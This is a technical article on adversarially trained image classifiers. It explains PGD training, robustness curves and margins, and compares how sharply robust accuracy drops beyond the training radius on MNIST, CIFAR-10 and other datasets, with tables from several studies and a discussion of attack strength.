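# Loss of robustness beyond the training radius in adversarially trained networks

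## Adversarial training, the perturbation radius and the robustness curve

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not change its label. The maximum size of these changes, chosen before training, is the training radius, ε (epsilon). The training procedure replaces each image with the version within this radius that causes the largest error in the current network, then adjusts the network to label that version correctly.

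Networks trained this way become much harder to fool inside the training radius, but their accuracy just past it depends on the data. On MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, a network can keep most of its accuracy up to the radius and lose nearly all of it slightly further out. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy starts falling well before the radius and continues to fall beyond it, without a sudden drop. Several authors call the MNIST pattern overfitting to the radius.

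### Adversarial examples

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a machine learning system make a mistake. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva et al., 2018) use a common example in which a network labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner when noise too faint for a person to notice is added.

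Random noise rarely has this effect. The noise has to be chosen for the particular network, as a linear classifier shows. The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get its score for the correct class. An attacker who may change every value by at most ε lowers the score most by moving each one by exactly ε, in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The score then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 input values (the number in a CIFAR-10 image), weights of size 0.1 and ε = 8/255, it falls by about 9.6. If the signs of the changes are random instead, their effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.17. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, and one hypothesis is that adversarial examples arise from the same accumulation of tiny changes.

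This calculation assumes that the attacker knows the weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluations make this assumption because it is unreasonable to expect a defence to stay secret.

### What a radius means for a pixel

An attacker with no limits could simply replace the pig with an airliner, so a limit on the size of the change is part of the problem. Size needs a measure, and the usual ones are norms. If δ is the list of changes to all the pixel values, the two most common are

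$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An L∞ radius limits how much each pixel can change, but the attacker can change all of them at once. An L2 radius limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. Some papers also use the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) and the L0 norm (the number of pixels changed).

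An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. At an L∞ radius of 0.3, a pixel at 0.5 can end up anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, and a pixel at 0 can rise to 0.3. The change is visible, but people can often still read the digit. CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The usual L∞ radius of 8/255 lets each value change by up to 8, so 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. On a scale from 0 to 1, this radius is about 0.031, roughly a tenth of the MNIST radius. It is smaller because noise obscures CIFAR-10 images more easily. Carlini and colleagues report that noise with an L∞ norm of 0.2 makes most of them unrecognisable.

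Radii measured in different norms cannot be compared directly. For CIFAR-10 the standard L2 radius is 0.5, according to Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*. Within that radius, an attacker could change a single colour value by half its range, or change every value equally by little more than 2 steps out of 255. The L∞ radius permits a change of 8/255 to every value, which has an L2 length of about 1.74.

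### The min-max objective and PGD

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on input x with correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

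The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is the training, which finds weights that keep the loss low even under the worst such change. The formula includes only changes of size up to ε, so with ε = 0.3, the loss at a point 0.31 away from a training image contributes nothing to that image's term.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is infeasible for a realistic network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For an L∞ radius, PGD runs as follows.

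1. Start from a random point in the box of permitted images, meaning those in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, keep only its sign, and move each pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip any pixel that has left the box back to the edge of the box, and to the valid range of brightness. This is the projection.
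4. Go back to step 2 until the planned number of steps is over.

In symbols, one round of steps 2 and 3 is

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)),\; x-\varepsilon,\; x+\varepsilon\big).$$

The sign appears because a small step limited to α per pixel raises the loss most when every pixel moves by the full α. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes one such step with α = ε.

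For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. Suppose a pixel has an original value of 0.50 and a random start of 0.74. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the pixel reaches 0.80 after six steps and clipping keeps it there. If the gradient keeps pointing down, the pixel reaches 0.34 after 40 steps, which is still above the lower limit of 0.20. For CIFAR-10, the training attack used 7 steps of size 2 and a radius of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

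Each training step draws a batch of images, runs PGD on each one, and updates the weights using the altered images and their original labels. Danskin's theorem supports this update because, under its assumptions, the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights is the ordinary gradient at the worst-case input. Those assumptions do not strictly hold for neural networks, which have kinks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily on both datasets.

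### Margins and the robustness curve

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network labels correctly. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark with public leaderboards, defines robust accuracy as the share that the network labels correctly under every permitted change. Robust accuracy can be measured at a radius other than the training radius, but only a larger radius shows how the network behaves beyond the training radius.

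The margin of an input ties all the test radii together. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define it as the size of the smallest change that makes the network wrong:

$$m(x,y) = \min\{\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta)\neq y\},$$

where f(x) is the label the network assigns to x. If the network already gets the unaltered input wrong, the smallest such change is no change at all and the margin is 0.

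Now fix a test radius ε. The network withstands every change of size up to ε on a given input exactly when the smallest successful change is larger than ε. So robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose margin exceeds ε. Over n test inputs,

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : m_i > \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The robustness curve plots this quantity against ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019), which proposed the name, plots robust error instead, so its curve is the same one upside down.

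Robust accuracy can never rise as ε grows, because any input with a margin above 0.4 also has a margin above 0.3. The loss of robust accuracy from radius a to a larger radius b equals the share of inputs with margins above a and at most b, so the curve drops sharply exactly where many margins fall within a narrow range. If a network's robust accuracy is 90% at ε = 0.30 and 10% at ε = 0.33, then 80% of the test inputs have margins in that range.

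Göpfert and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a classifier's decision boundary is a parabola and every data point lies at L2 distance exactly 1 from it. The L2 error curve jumps from zero to one at radius 1, while the L∞ and L1 curves climb in several steps because the points lie at varying distances from the boundary in those norms. This cannot happen with a linear classifier, because changing the norm only stretches or squeezes its curve. Claims that a neural network's robustness drops sharply should therefore include the norm.

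### Ten inputs, two models

Suppose two models, both trained at radius 0.3, classify the same ten test inputs. Their margins, sorted from small to large, are:

- Spread model: 0, 0.14, 0.31, 0.33, 0.36, 0.38, 0.41, 0.43, 0.46, 0.49
- Bunched model: 0, 0.14, 0.305, 0.308, 0.310, 0.312, 0.315, 0.318, 0.322, 0.328

Each model misclassifies one input without any perturbation, and an attacker can make it misclassify another with a perturbation well inside the training radius. It still classifies the other eight correctly under attack at radius 0.3. Counting the margins above each test radius gives the two curves.

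| Test radius | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread model | 90% | 80% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Bunched model | 90% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two models have the same robust accuracy at 0.3, and their average margins are close, at 0.33 and 0.27. At 0.35, however, one model still gets six inputs right and the other gets none, a difference that testing only at 0.3 would miss. The models tie at 0.3 only in robust accuracy. Training minimises a smoother loss that also depends on how confident the network is in the correct answer, and Ding and colleagues prove a theorem on when lowering that kind of loss at a fixed radius enlarges a margin.

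Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, draw a similar pair of classifiers whose ranking reverses as the radius grows. At radius ε their robust errors are 0 and 0.5, and at 2ε they are 1 and 0.5. Of the 22 publications on adversarial robustness they examined from three major machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single radius, which is not enough to distinguish the spread model from the bunched one. Scionis and colleagues find pairs of published defences whose curves cross beyond the customary radius.

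Real curves are less regular than the toy ones. But Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resembles the bunched model, with a sharp drop shortly after 0.3, and CIFAR-10 networks look more like the spread model.

### Radius and attack compute

The word "budget" has two meanings in this literature. The perturbation budget is the radius within which the attacker may move the input. The query budget, or attack strength, is the compute the attacker may use, measured in gradient steps and random starts. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) plots accuracy against each budget separately.

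Mądry and colleagues' results show that PGD attacks with more steps or more starts lower accuracy even at a fixed radius. Their MNIST network has 98.8% clean accuracy. At radius 0.3, PGD with 40 steps and one start reduces this to 93.2%. Accuracy is 91.8% with 100 steps and one start, 90.4% with 40 steps and 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, going from 7 steps to 20 lowers accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. These drops don't measure robustness beyond the training radius. Each network's margins are the same under every attack, but the stronger attacks find more of the adversarial examples within the radius.

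A formula gives the exact margin of a linear classifier, but for a neural network, an attack finds a change to the input that causes a misclassification, and a smaller one may exist. The distance found is therefore never less than the true margin, and the measured robustness curve lies on or above the true one. Certified methods prove that no adversarial example exists within some radius, so they give a lower bound on robustness, and *RobustBench* warns that this bound is often far too low.

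Dong and colleagues consider resistance to compute worth measuring in itself. By their standard, a defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 attack steps is more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10. Carlini and colleagues object that few realistic attackers can run 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Their view is the better one for questions about where the margins lie. The radius is part of the problem's definition, and compute should increase until the result stops changing. A simple test is to double the number of steps and check that the attack does not succeed more often. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though one case needed a million.

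Some attacks search directly for the smallest successful change to each input, so a single run yields the whole curve. PGD works at one radius at a time, so evaluators use binary search to find the smallest radius at which it succeeds on each input. An attack that succeeds less often at a larger radius is faulty, because every change allowed at the smaller radius is still allowed. At an L∞ radius of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that radius or beyond. The curve of an MNIST network trained at 0.3 therefore has only the range from 0.3 to 0.5 in which to fall to chance, while that of a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 (about 0.03) has the range from 0.03 to 0.5.

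## How sharp the drop is on different datasets

Mądry and colleagues reported the sharp drop on MNIST only as a plot. Other researchers have since measured many more networks in the same way, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other datasets, and their tables allow a comparison.

### A test for a sudden drop

Every robustness curve falls eventually, so some loss of accuracy beyond the training radius needs no special explanation. The interesting claim is that the curve falls much faster just past the training radius than just before it. To check this, choose a step h and divide the accuracy lost over the first step beyond the training radius ε by the accuracy lost over the last step before it:

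$$D = \frac{\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)-\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon+h)}{\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon-h)-\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)}.$$

This drop ratio is close to 1 when the curve is straight around the training radius. In terms of margins, it compares the number of inputs with margins within h above ε to the number with margins within h below.

D can be large even when the network loses little accuracy. A network that loses 0.1 percentage points before the training radius and 1 point after it has a D of 10, so the loss in percentage points matters too. Many robustness curves are also S-shaped, so D is somewhat above 1 at any radius on the upper bend, where the curve gets steeper, whatever radius the network was trained at. If networks trained at a different radius have a similar D at the same point, the bend has little to do with the training radius.

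### MNIST

The most useful numbers come from Ding and colleagues, who trained a series of networks, each at one fixed radius, and tested them all at the same set of radii. Their MNIST network has the same small design that Mądry and colleagues used, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. They attacked each network using PGD with 100 steps from 50 random starts. They also tested it on adversarial examples made in the same way against the 17 other networks, which brought the total to 900 attacks per image. An image counts as correct only if the network labels it correctly under all 900.

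The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under L∞ attacks. The last column is the drop ratio at the training radius, with a step of 0.1.

| Training radius | Clean | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 99.21 | 73.58 | 2.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |
| 0.1 | 99.40 | 96.35 | 48.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 15.7 |
| 0.2 | 99.22 | 97.44 | 92.12 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 17.2 |
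| 0.3 | 98.96 | 97.90 | 96.00 | 91.76 | 0.22 | 21.6 |
| 0.4 | 96.64 | 94.69 | 91.57 | 86.49 | 77.47 | – |

The network trained at 0.3 loses 4.24 points of accuracy between 0.2 and 0.3, and 91.54 points between 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.4 it classifies about 22 of the 10,000 test images correctly. The network trained at 0.2 collapses similarly between 0.2 and 0.3. The network trained at 0.1 falls to zero more gradually, losing about 48 points in each of two steps.

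The drop also moves with the training radius. At a test radius of 0.2, the network trained at 0.2 has a ratio of 17.2, compared with 2.2 for the network trained at 0.3. At 0.3, the network trained at 0.4 still classifies 86.49% of images correctly, so the digits themselves do not force accuracy to vanish past 0.3. The ordinary network also loses 71 points between 0.1 and 0.2, so a fall of this size within a window of 0.1 is not peculiar to adversarial training on MNIST. Adversarial training adds a long, nearly flat stretch that ends at about the training radius.

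Ding and colleagues also retested Mądry and colleagues' released MNIST network. Its robust accuracy is 94.83% at radius 0.2, 89.64% at 0.3 and 0.11% at 0.4, so the second drop is 17.3 times the first. A network trained at 0.3 with TRADES, a method that splits the training loss into an accuracy term and a robustness term, scores 97.27%, 94.11% and 0.05% at the same radii. Its second drop is nearly 30 times the first. The sharp drop on MNIST is therefore not limited to one training run or one version of the loss.

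The test radii are 0.1 apart, so the table can't show where between 0.3 and 0.4 the accuracy disappears. The drop soon after 0.3 is visible only in the plot by Mądry and colleagues. Ding and colleagues kept the version of each network that had the largest average margin on held-out images. If anything, this rule favours networks whose robustness extends past the training radius, but the accuracy of those trained at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 still collapses beyond it.

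Sharp drops can also make an ensemble much less robust than one of its members. Ding and colleagues combined MNIST networks trained at different radii by taking the majority label. The ensemble scores 3.37% at radius 0.3, while the network trained at 0.3 scores 91.76%. They attribute this to the members' sharp drops, which makes sense, since the networks trained at 0.1 and 0.2 are almost always wrong at 0.3 and make the majority label wrong too. On CIFAR-10, the same procedure does not lower the score. The ensemble scores 46.95% at 8/255, compared with 46.47% for the network trained at that radius.

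### CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues used a WideResNet-28-4, a residual network 28 layers deep and four times the standard width. The test attack again had 100 steps, with 10 random starts. Each image faced 320 attacks in total, including examples taken from other networks. The drop ratio uses a step of 4/255, and the column heads give the test radius in units of 1/255.

| Training radius | Clean | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | D |
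|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90.44 | 66.31 | 33.49 | 12.22 | 3.01 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| 8/255 | 85.14 | 67.73 | 46.47 | 26.63 | 12.33 | 4.69 | 1.56 | 0.9 |
| 12/255 | 77.86 | 63.88 | 48.22 | 32.13 | 18.67 | 9.48 | 4.05 | 0.8 |
| 16/255 | 68.86 | 57.99 | 46.09 | 33.64 | 22.73 | 13.37 | 7.01 | 0.9 |
| 20/255 | 61.06 | 51.72 | 43.13 | 33.73 | 24.55 | 15.66 | 9.05 | 0.7 |

None of these networks drops sharply in robustness at its training radius. The one trained at 8/255 loses 21.26 points between 4/255 and 8/255 and 19.84 points between 8/255 and 12/255. Four of the five ratios are below 1, so those curves are slightly steeper before the training radius than after it. In the retest, the network released by Mądry and colleagues also loses slightly more in the interval before 8/255 (23.33 points) than in the interval after it (19.65 points).

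A CIFAR-10 network has less accuracy left to lose by the time it reaches its training radius, which could keep the loss beyond it small. Dividing each loss by the accuracy remaining at the start of the step corrects for this. For the network trained at 8/255, each 4/255 increase in the attack radius, starting from zero, causes errors on a larger share of the inputs the network still classified correctly: 20%, 31%, 43%, 54% and 62%. The share rises steadily and doesn't jump at 8/255. For the MNIST network trained at 0.3, the shares over steps of 0.1 are 1%, 2%, 4% and 99.8%.

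The choice of step also makes little difference. A step of 0.1 is a third of the MNIST training radius, while 4/255 is half of the CIFAR-10 one. With a step equal to the training radius, the CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 loses 38.67 points from 0 to 8/255 and 34.14 points from 8/255 to 16/255. The MNIST network trained at 0.2 loses 7.10 points from 0 to 0.2 and the remaining 92.12 by 0.4.

These accuracies are upper limits because they were measured with attacks. For an L∞-trained MNIST network, *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) shows the measured accuracy curve shifting downwards as the attack improves.

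### The same two datasets under L2 attacks

The tables so far use the L∞ norm, and the MNIST result depends on that. Ding and colleagues also trained and tested the same two architectures with L2 radii, spaced 1.0 apart on MNIST and 0.5 apart on CIFAR-10. They used 1,200 attacks per image on MNIST and 260 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training radius (L2) | One step below | At the training radius | One step above | D |
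|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 99.30 | 95.06 | 46.84 | 11.4 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 94.82 | 72.70 | 14.20 | 2.6 |
| MNIST | 3.0 | 71.03 | 38.93 | 4.71 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 89.10 | 65.61 | 33.21 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 66.69 | 46.08 | 26.05 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 48.32 | 33.72 | 20.07 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 35.29 | 23.15 | 13.56 | 0.8 |

CIFAR-10 looks the same as before, but MNIST looks different. On MNIST, the curve does not bend at the training radius for the network trained at 3.0, and it bends only mildly for the one trained at 2.0. Only the network trained at 1.0 seems to have a sudden drop, but much of that bend appears regardless of the training radius. At a test radius of 1.0, the ratio is 5.6 for the network trained at 2.0 and 5.1 for the ordinary network.

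The margins are consistent with this. Ding and colleagues estimated them on 1,000 test images with an attack that searches for the smallest successful L2 change. For the network trained at radius 1.0, the median margin is 1.95 and three quarters of the margins are above about 1.58, so most of the loss between radius 1.0 and radius 2.0 happens in the upper half of that interval. The ordinary network's median is 1.57, so training at 1.0 moved the whole distribution outwards by about 0.4 instead of concentrating it just past 1.0.

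Ding and colleagues describe the drop on MNIST as very sharp in both the L∞ and L2 norms. Their figures support this for L∞, but at best weakly for L2.

### Fashion-MNIST and traffic signs

Fashion-MNIST contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing in ten classes, the same format as MNIST. It is harder to classify, so it is a reasonable test of whether the sharp drop occurs only on handwritten digits.

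*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) trained two small networks on the same dataset, each with two convolutional layers, one at an L∞ radius of 0.1 and the other at 0.2. The training loss weighted clean and adversarial images equally. The test attack was PGD with 20 steps and three random starts, which is weaker than the one Ding and colleagues used. The network trained at 0.1 has 86.02% clean accuracy, 72.98% robust accuracy at 0.1 and 8.35% at 0.2. It loses 13.04 points over the first 0.1 and 64.63 over the second, a drop ratio of 5.0. The network trained at 0.2 has 84.43% clean accuracy, 75.26% robust accuracy at 0.1 and 68.24% at 0.2, so its accuracy does not drop sharply between 0.1 and 0.2.

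That is a sudden drop by the test above, and it moves with the training radius. The ratio is smaller than on MNIST, mainly because the Fashion-MNIST networks lose more before the training radius. The MNIST network trained at 0.1 loses only 3.05 points over the first step and 47.84 over the second. The evidence is limited because each Fashion-MNIST network has results at only two radii, and nobody attacked the second network beyond 0.2.

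Risse and colleagues provide full curves for four datasets, all under L∞ PGD and for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, both with a training radius of 0.1, the slope of the curve changes at about that radius. They write that these changes "could be a sign of overfitting" to the radius. They report no such change for CIFAR-10 (training radius 2/255) or for a dataset of German traffic signs (training radius 4/255).

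There are two reasons to treat this comparison as supporting evidence only. First, the networks come from a method that combines adversarial training with maximum margin regularisation, a penalty that pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, so adversarial training alone may not be responsible for the shape. Second, the two datasets with a visible bend have much larger training radii than the other two. A radius of 0.1 is 25.5/255, more than twelve times the CIFAR-10 radius.

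Plain adversarial training does not allow the datasets to be compared at equal radii. When Ding and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, 28/255 and 32/255, accuracy was about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. MNIST has a similar limit at a larger radius. A network trained at 0.45 scores 11.35% at every test radius, including zero.

### Finer steps, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

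Testing only every 4/255 could miss a small, sudden drop just past the training radius. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, tested at closer intervals. They trained separate networks at radii of 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 for 200 passes through the data and attacked each with 20-step PGD. The table below gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18, a standard residual network with 18 layers, and its column heads again give the test radius in units of 1/255.

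| Training radius | Clean | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 39.67 | 31.23 | 24.93 | 20.50 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 51.46 | 42.65 | 34.67 | 28.68 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 58.19 | 50.60 | 43.32 | 36.57 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 60.05 | 54.47 | 48.70 | 43.10 |

The network trained at 4/255 shows no sudden drop beyond its training radius, even when measured in steps of 1/255. It loses about 6.6 points per 1/255 between 2/255 and 4/255, then 7.3, 7.6, 7.3 and 6.8 points in the next four steps.

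The same study covers CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes. It also repeats everything with a WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network. With a step equal to the training radius, the drop ratios are:

| Dataset | Network | Trained at 1/255 | Trained at 2/255 | Trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
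| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

All 18 ratios lie between 0.7 and 1.6. The upper bend of an S-shaped curve produces the ratios above 1 on CIFAR-10. For example, the ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 has a ratio of 1.2 at a test radius of 4/255, although that radius has no special role in its training. The network trained at 4/255 has a ratio of 1.3. On Tiny-ImageNet, the accuracy of the ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 falls from 55.44% on clean images to 42.58% at 4/255 and 33.46% at 8/255, a gentler slope past the training radius than before it.

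Using a stronger attack does not change the pattern on CIFAR-10. Hou and Liu repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks that needs no tuning. Accuracy falls under AutoAttack, to 26.78% at 8/255 for the ResNet-18 trained at 4/255, but the ratios for the two architectures stay between 0.9 and 1.5. The grid stops at 8/255, so it has no measurements beyond the training radius for networks trained at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 networks of Ding and colleagues provide such measurements for one dataset.

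Hou and Liu write that adversarially trained models "overfit to their specific training budget", which is their motivation for a network that takes the radius as an extra input. Their evidence is that the best network for a given test radius is usually the one trained at that radius, a pattern they call diagonal dominance. Excluding their own method, this holds in 24 of the 30 combinations of dataset, architecture and test radius. In the other six, the network trained at the next larger radius did best. Some of the margins are very small. At a test radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the WideResNet trained at 2/255 scores 81.91% and the one trained at 4/255 scores 81.90%.

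Diagonal dominance is a ranking of different networks at one test radius, so it can hold without any network having a sudden drop. Each network loses some clean accuracy in exchange for robustness at larger radii, so the one trained for a given radius tends to make the best compromise there. The MNIST networks trained at 0.2 and 0.3 do drop suddenly. Each scores below 1% when tested 0.1 past its training radius, while the networks trained at those larger radii still score 91.76% at 0.3 and 77.47% at 0.4. The MNIST network trained at 0.1 falls less far, to 48.51% at 0.2, where the network trained at 0.2 scores 92.12%. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained at 4/255 scores 36.57% against attacks of 8/255, 6.5 points below the 43.10% of one trained at 8/255.

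### Text and full-size photographs

In their one experiment outside images, Hou and Liu trained classifiers based on the language model BERT to sort news articles by topic, and attacked them with TextFooler, which replaces words with similar ones. The radius here is the largest difference in meaning that the attacker may introduce with each replacement, measured by numerical representations of the words. The classifier trained at 0.5 scores 47.9% at 0.3, 29.6% at 0.5 and 15.7% at 0.7, so it loses fewer points beyond its training radius (13.9) than before it (18.3). The results also show no diagonal dominance, because at every test radius from 0.3 upwards, the classifier with the largest training radius, 0.9, does best among those trained at a fixed radius.

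In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks on full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and tested each with 50-step PGD at L∞ radii that doubled from 1/255 to 32/255. During training, they drew the attack radius at random between zero and a maximum, so the networks' accuracy beyond that maximum can't be compared directly with that of a network trained at one fixed radius. The attacks were also easier to withstand than those in the other studies, because they had to push each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class, whereas Ding and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success.

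## Whether the attacks measure the drop correctly

Attacks can miss adversarial examples, so a measured robustness curve can lie above the true one but never below it. Misses inside the training radius make the flat part of the curve too high and the drop look sharper than it is, while misses beyond the radius make the drop look gentler.

On MNIST, Ding and colleagues' attacks left their network trained at a radius of 0.3 with 0.22% accuracy at a radius of 0.4. A better attack could only lower that figure, so the collapse is real. The high accuracy at radii below 0.3 is in doubt.

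The attacks may not measure the drop correctly, because adversarial training can lower the loss on PGD's examples in two ways. It can move the decision boundary away from the images, or it can shape the loss so that PGD's gradients don't lead to the adversarial examples that remain. The second is called gradient masking, and training with single-step attacks can produce it. If masking explained the MNIST result, 0.3 would only be the radius at which PGD starts to find adversarial examples, and many images would have them at much smaller radii.

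### Setting the attack for each radius

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) point out in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the gradient at an unaltered image is usually too small for an attack to make efficient progress. PGD therefore takes steps of a fixed length, and the right length depends on the radius.

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST training attack took 40 steps of 0.01, so each pixel could change by at most 0.4. At radius 0.3, a mid-grey pixel can lie anywhere in an interval 0.6 wide. At radius 0.4 the interval is 0.8 wide, and the same attack can cross only half of it. Keeping these settings while raising the test radius would make accuracy seem to fall more slowly than it does. If the step is too long for a small radius, clipping sends each pixel back and forth between the two ends of its interval.

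The usual remedy is to set the step size to a fraction of the radius. Dong and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.15ε, enough to cross the full interval from −ε to ε one and a half times. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* compared step sizes from ε down to ε/75 on several networks and chose ε/10 for L∞, ε/4 for L2 and ε/2 for L1, with 150 steps in most tests.

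A larger radius needs more starts as well as a larger step. The same paper reports attacks at five closely spaced L∞ radii on Mądry and colleagues' released MNIST network, which was trained at 0.3. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on the first 1,000 test images. DeepFool is a fast older attack that stops at the first misclassified point it reaches. DAA is the distributionally adversarial attack by Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), and FAB is the fast adaptive boundary attack that the paper proposes.

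| Attack | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 95.2 | 94.7 | 93.9 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| PGD, 1 start | 95.0 | 93.1 | 91.3 | 74.9 | 32.1 |
| PGD, 100 starts | 93.7 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 64.7 | 13.8 |
| DAA, 50 starts | 93.7 | 91.1 | 87.2 | 64.2 | 11.7 |
| FAB, 100 starts | 93.9 | 91.7 | 88.5 | 81.3 | 23.8 |

Increasing the number of PGD starts from 1 to 100 lowers measured accuracy by 1.3 points at radius 0.2, 3.7 points at 0.3 and 18.3 points at 0.35. The single-start attack understates the loss between 0.3 and 0.35, measuring 59.2 points compared with 73.8 points with 100 starts. It also overstates the drop ratio at the training radius, giving 33 instead of 19 with a step of 0.05, because it misses much of the small loss before 0.3. DeepFool does not detect the drop at all.

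These radii also show where the accuracy drops, which test radii 0.1 apart could not. Based on the lowest accuracy in each column, the network loses 23 points between 0.3 and 0.325 and another 52.5 by 0.35.

### The MNIST estimate as attacks improved

Mądry and colleagues' strongest attack left the network with 89.3% accuracy at radius 0.3. They released the weights in October 2017 through *mnist challenge*, a public contest to attack the network. Zheng, Chen and Ren lowered the estimate to 88.79%. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, ran many kinds of attack, kept the best result for each image and got 88%. The 87.2% in the table comes from a subset of the test images, so it isn't directly comparable to these figures.

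These improvements are small compared with what would remove the drop. A straight line between the lowest measured accuracies at 0.25 (91.1%) and 0.35 (11.7%) passes through about 51% at 0.3, where the measured accuracy is 87.2%. For the true accuracy at 0.3 to lie on that line, the attacks would have to be missing adversarial examples for about 36% of all test images, or more if the true accuracy at 0.25 is below 91.1%.

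Mądry and colleagues looked for such hidden examples by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist, but concluded that gradient methods would rarely find them. The experiment can't rule out masking, because every run used the same kind of gradient.

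FAB is a better test because it works differently. Instead of raising the loss inside a fixed radius, it looks for the nearest misclassified point:

1. At the current point, approximate the boundary with each other class by a flat surface, using the differences between the class scores and their gradients, and pick the nearest surface.
2. Project both the current point and the original image onto that surface, keeping all pixels in the valid range.
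3. Move to a weighted average of the two projections, slightly overshooting the surface. The share given to the original image keeps the search close to it.
4. If the new point is misclassified, record it, go back a tenth of the way towards the original image and continue from there.

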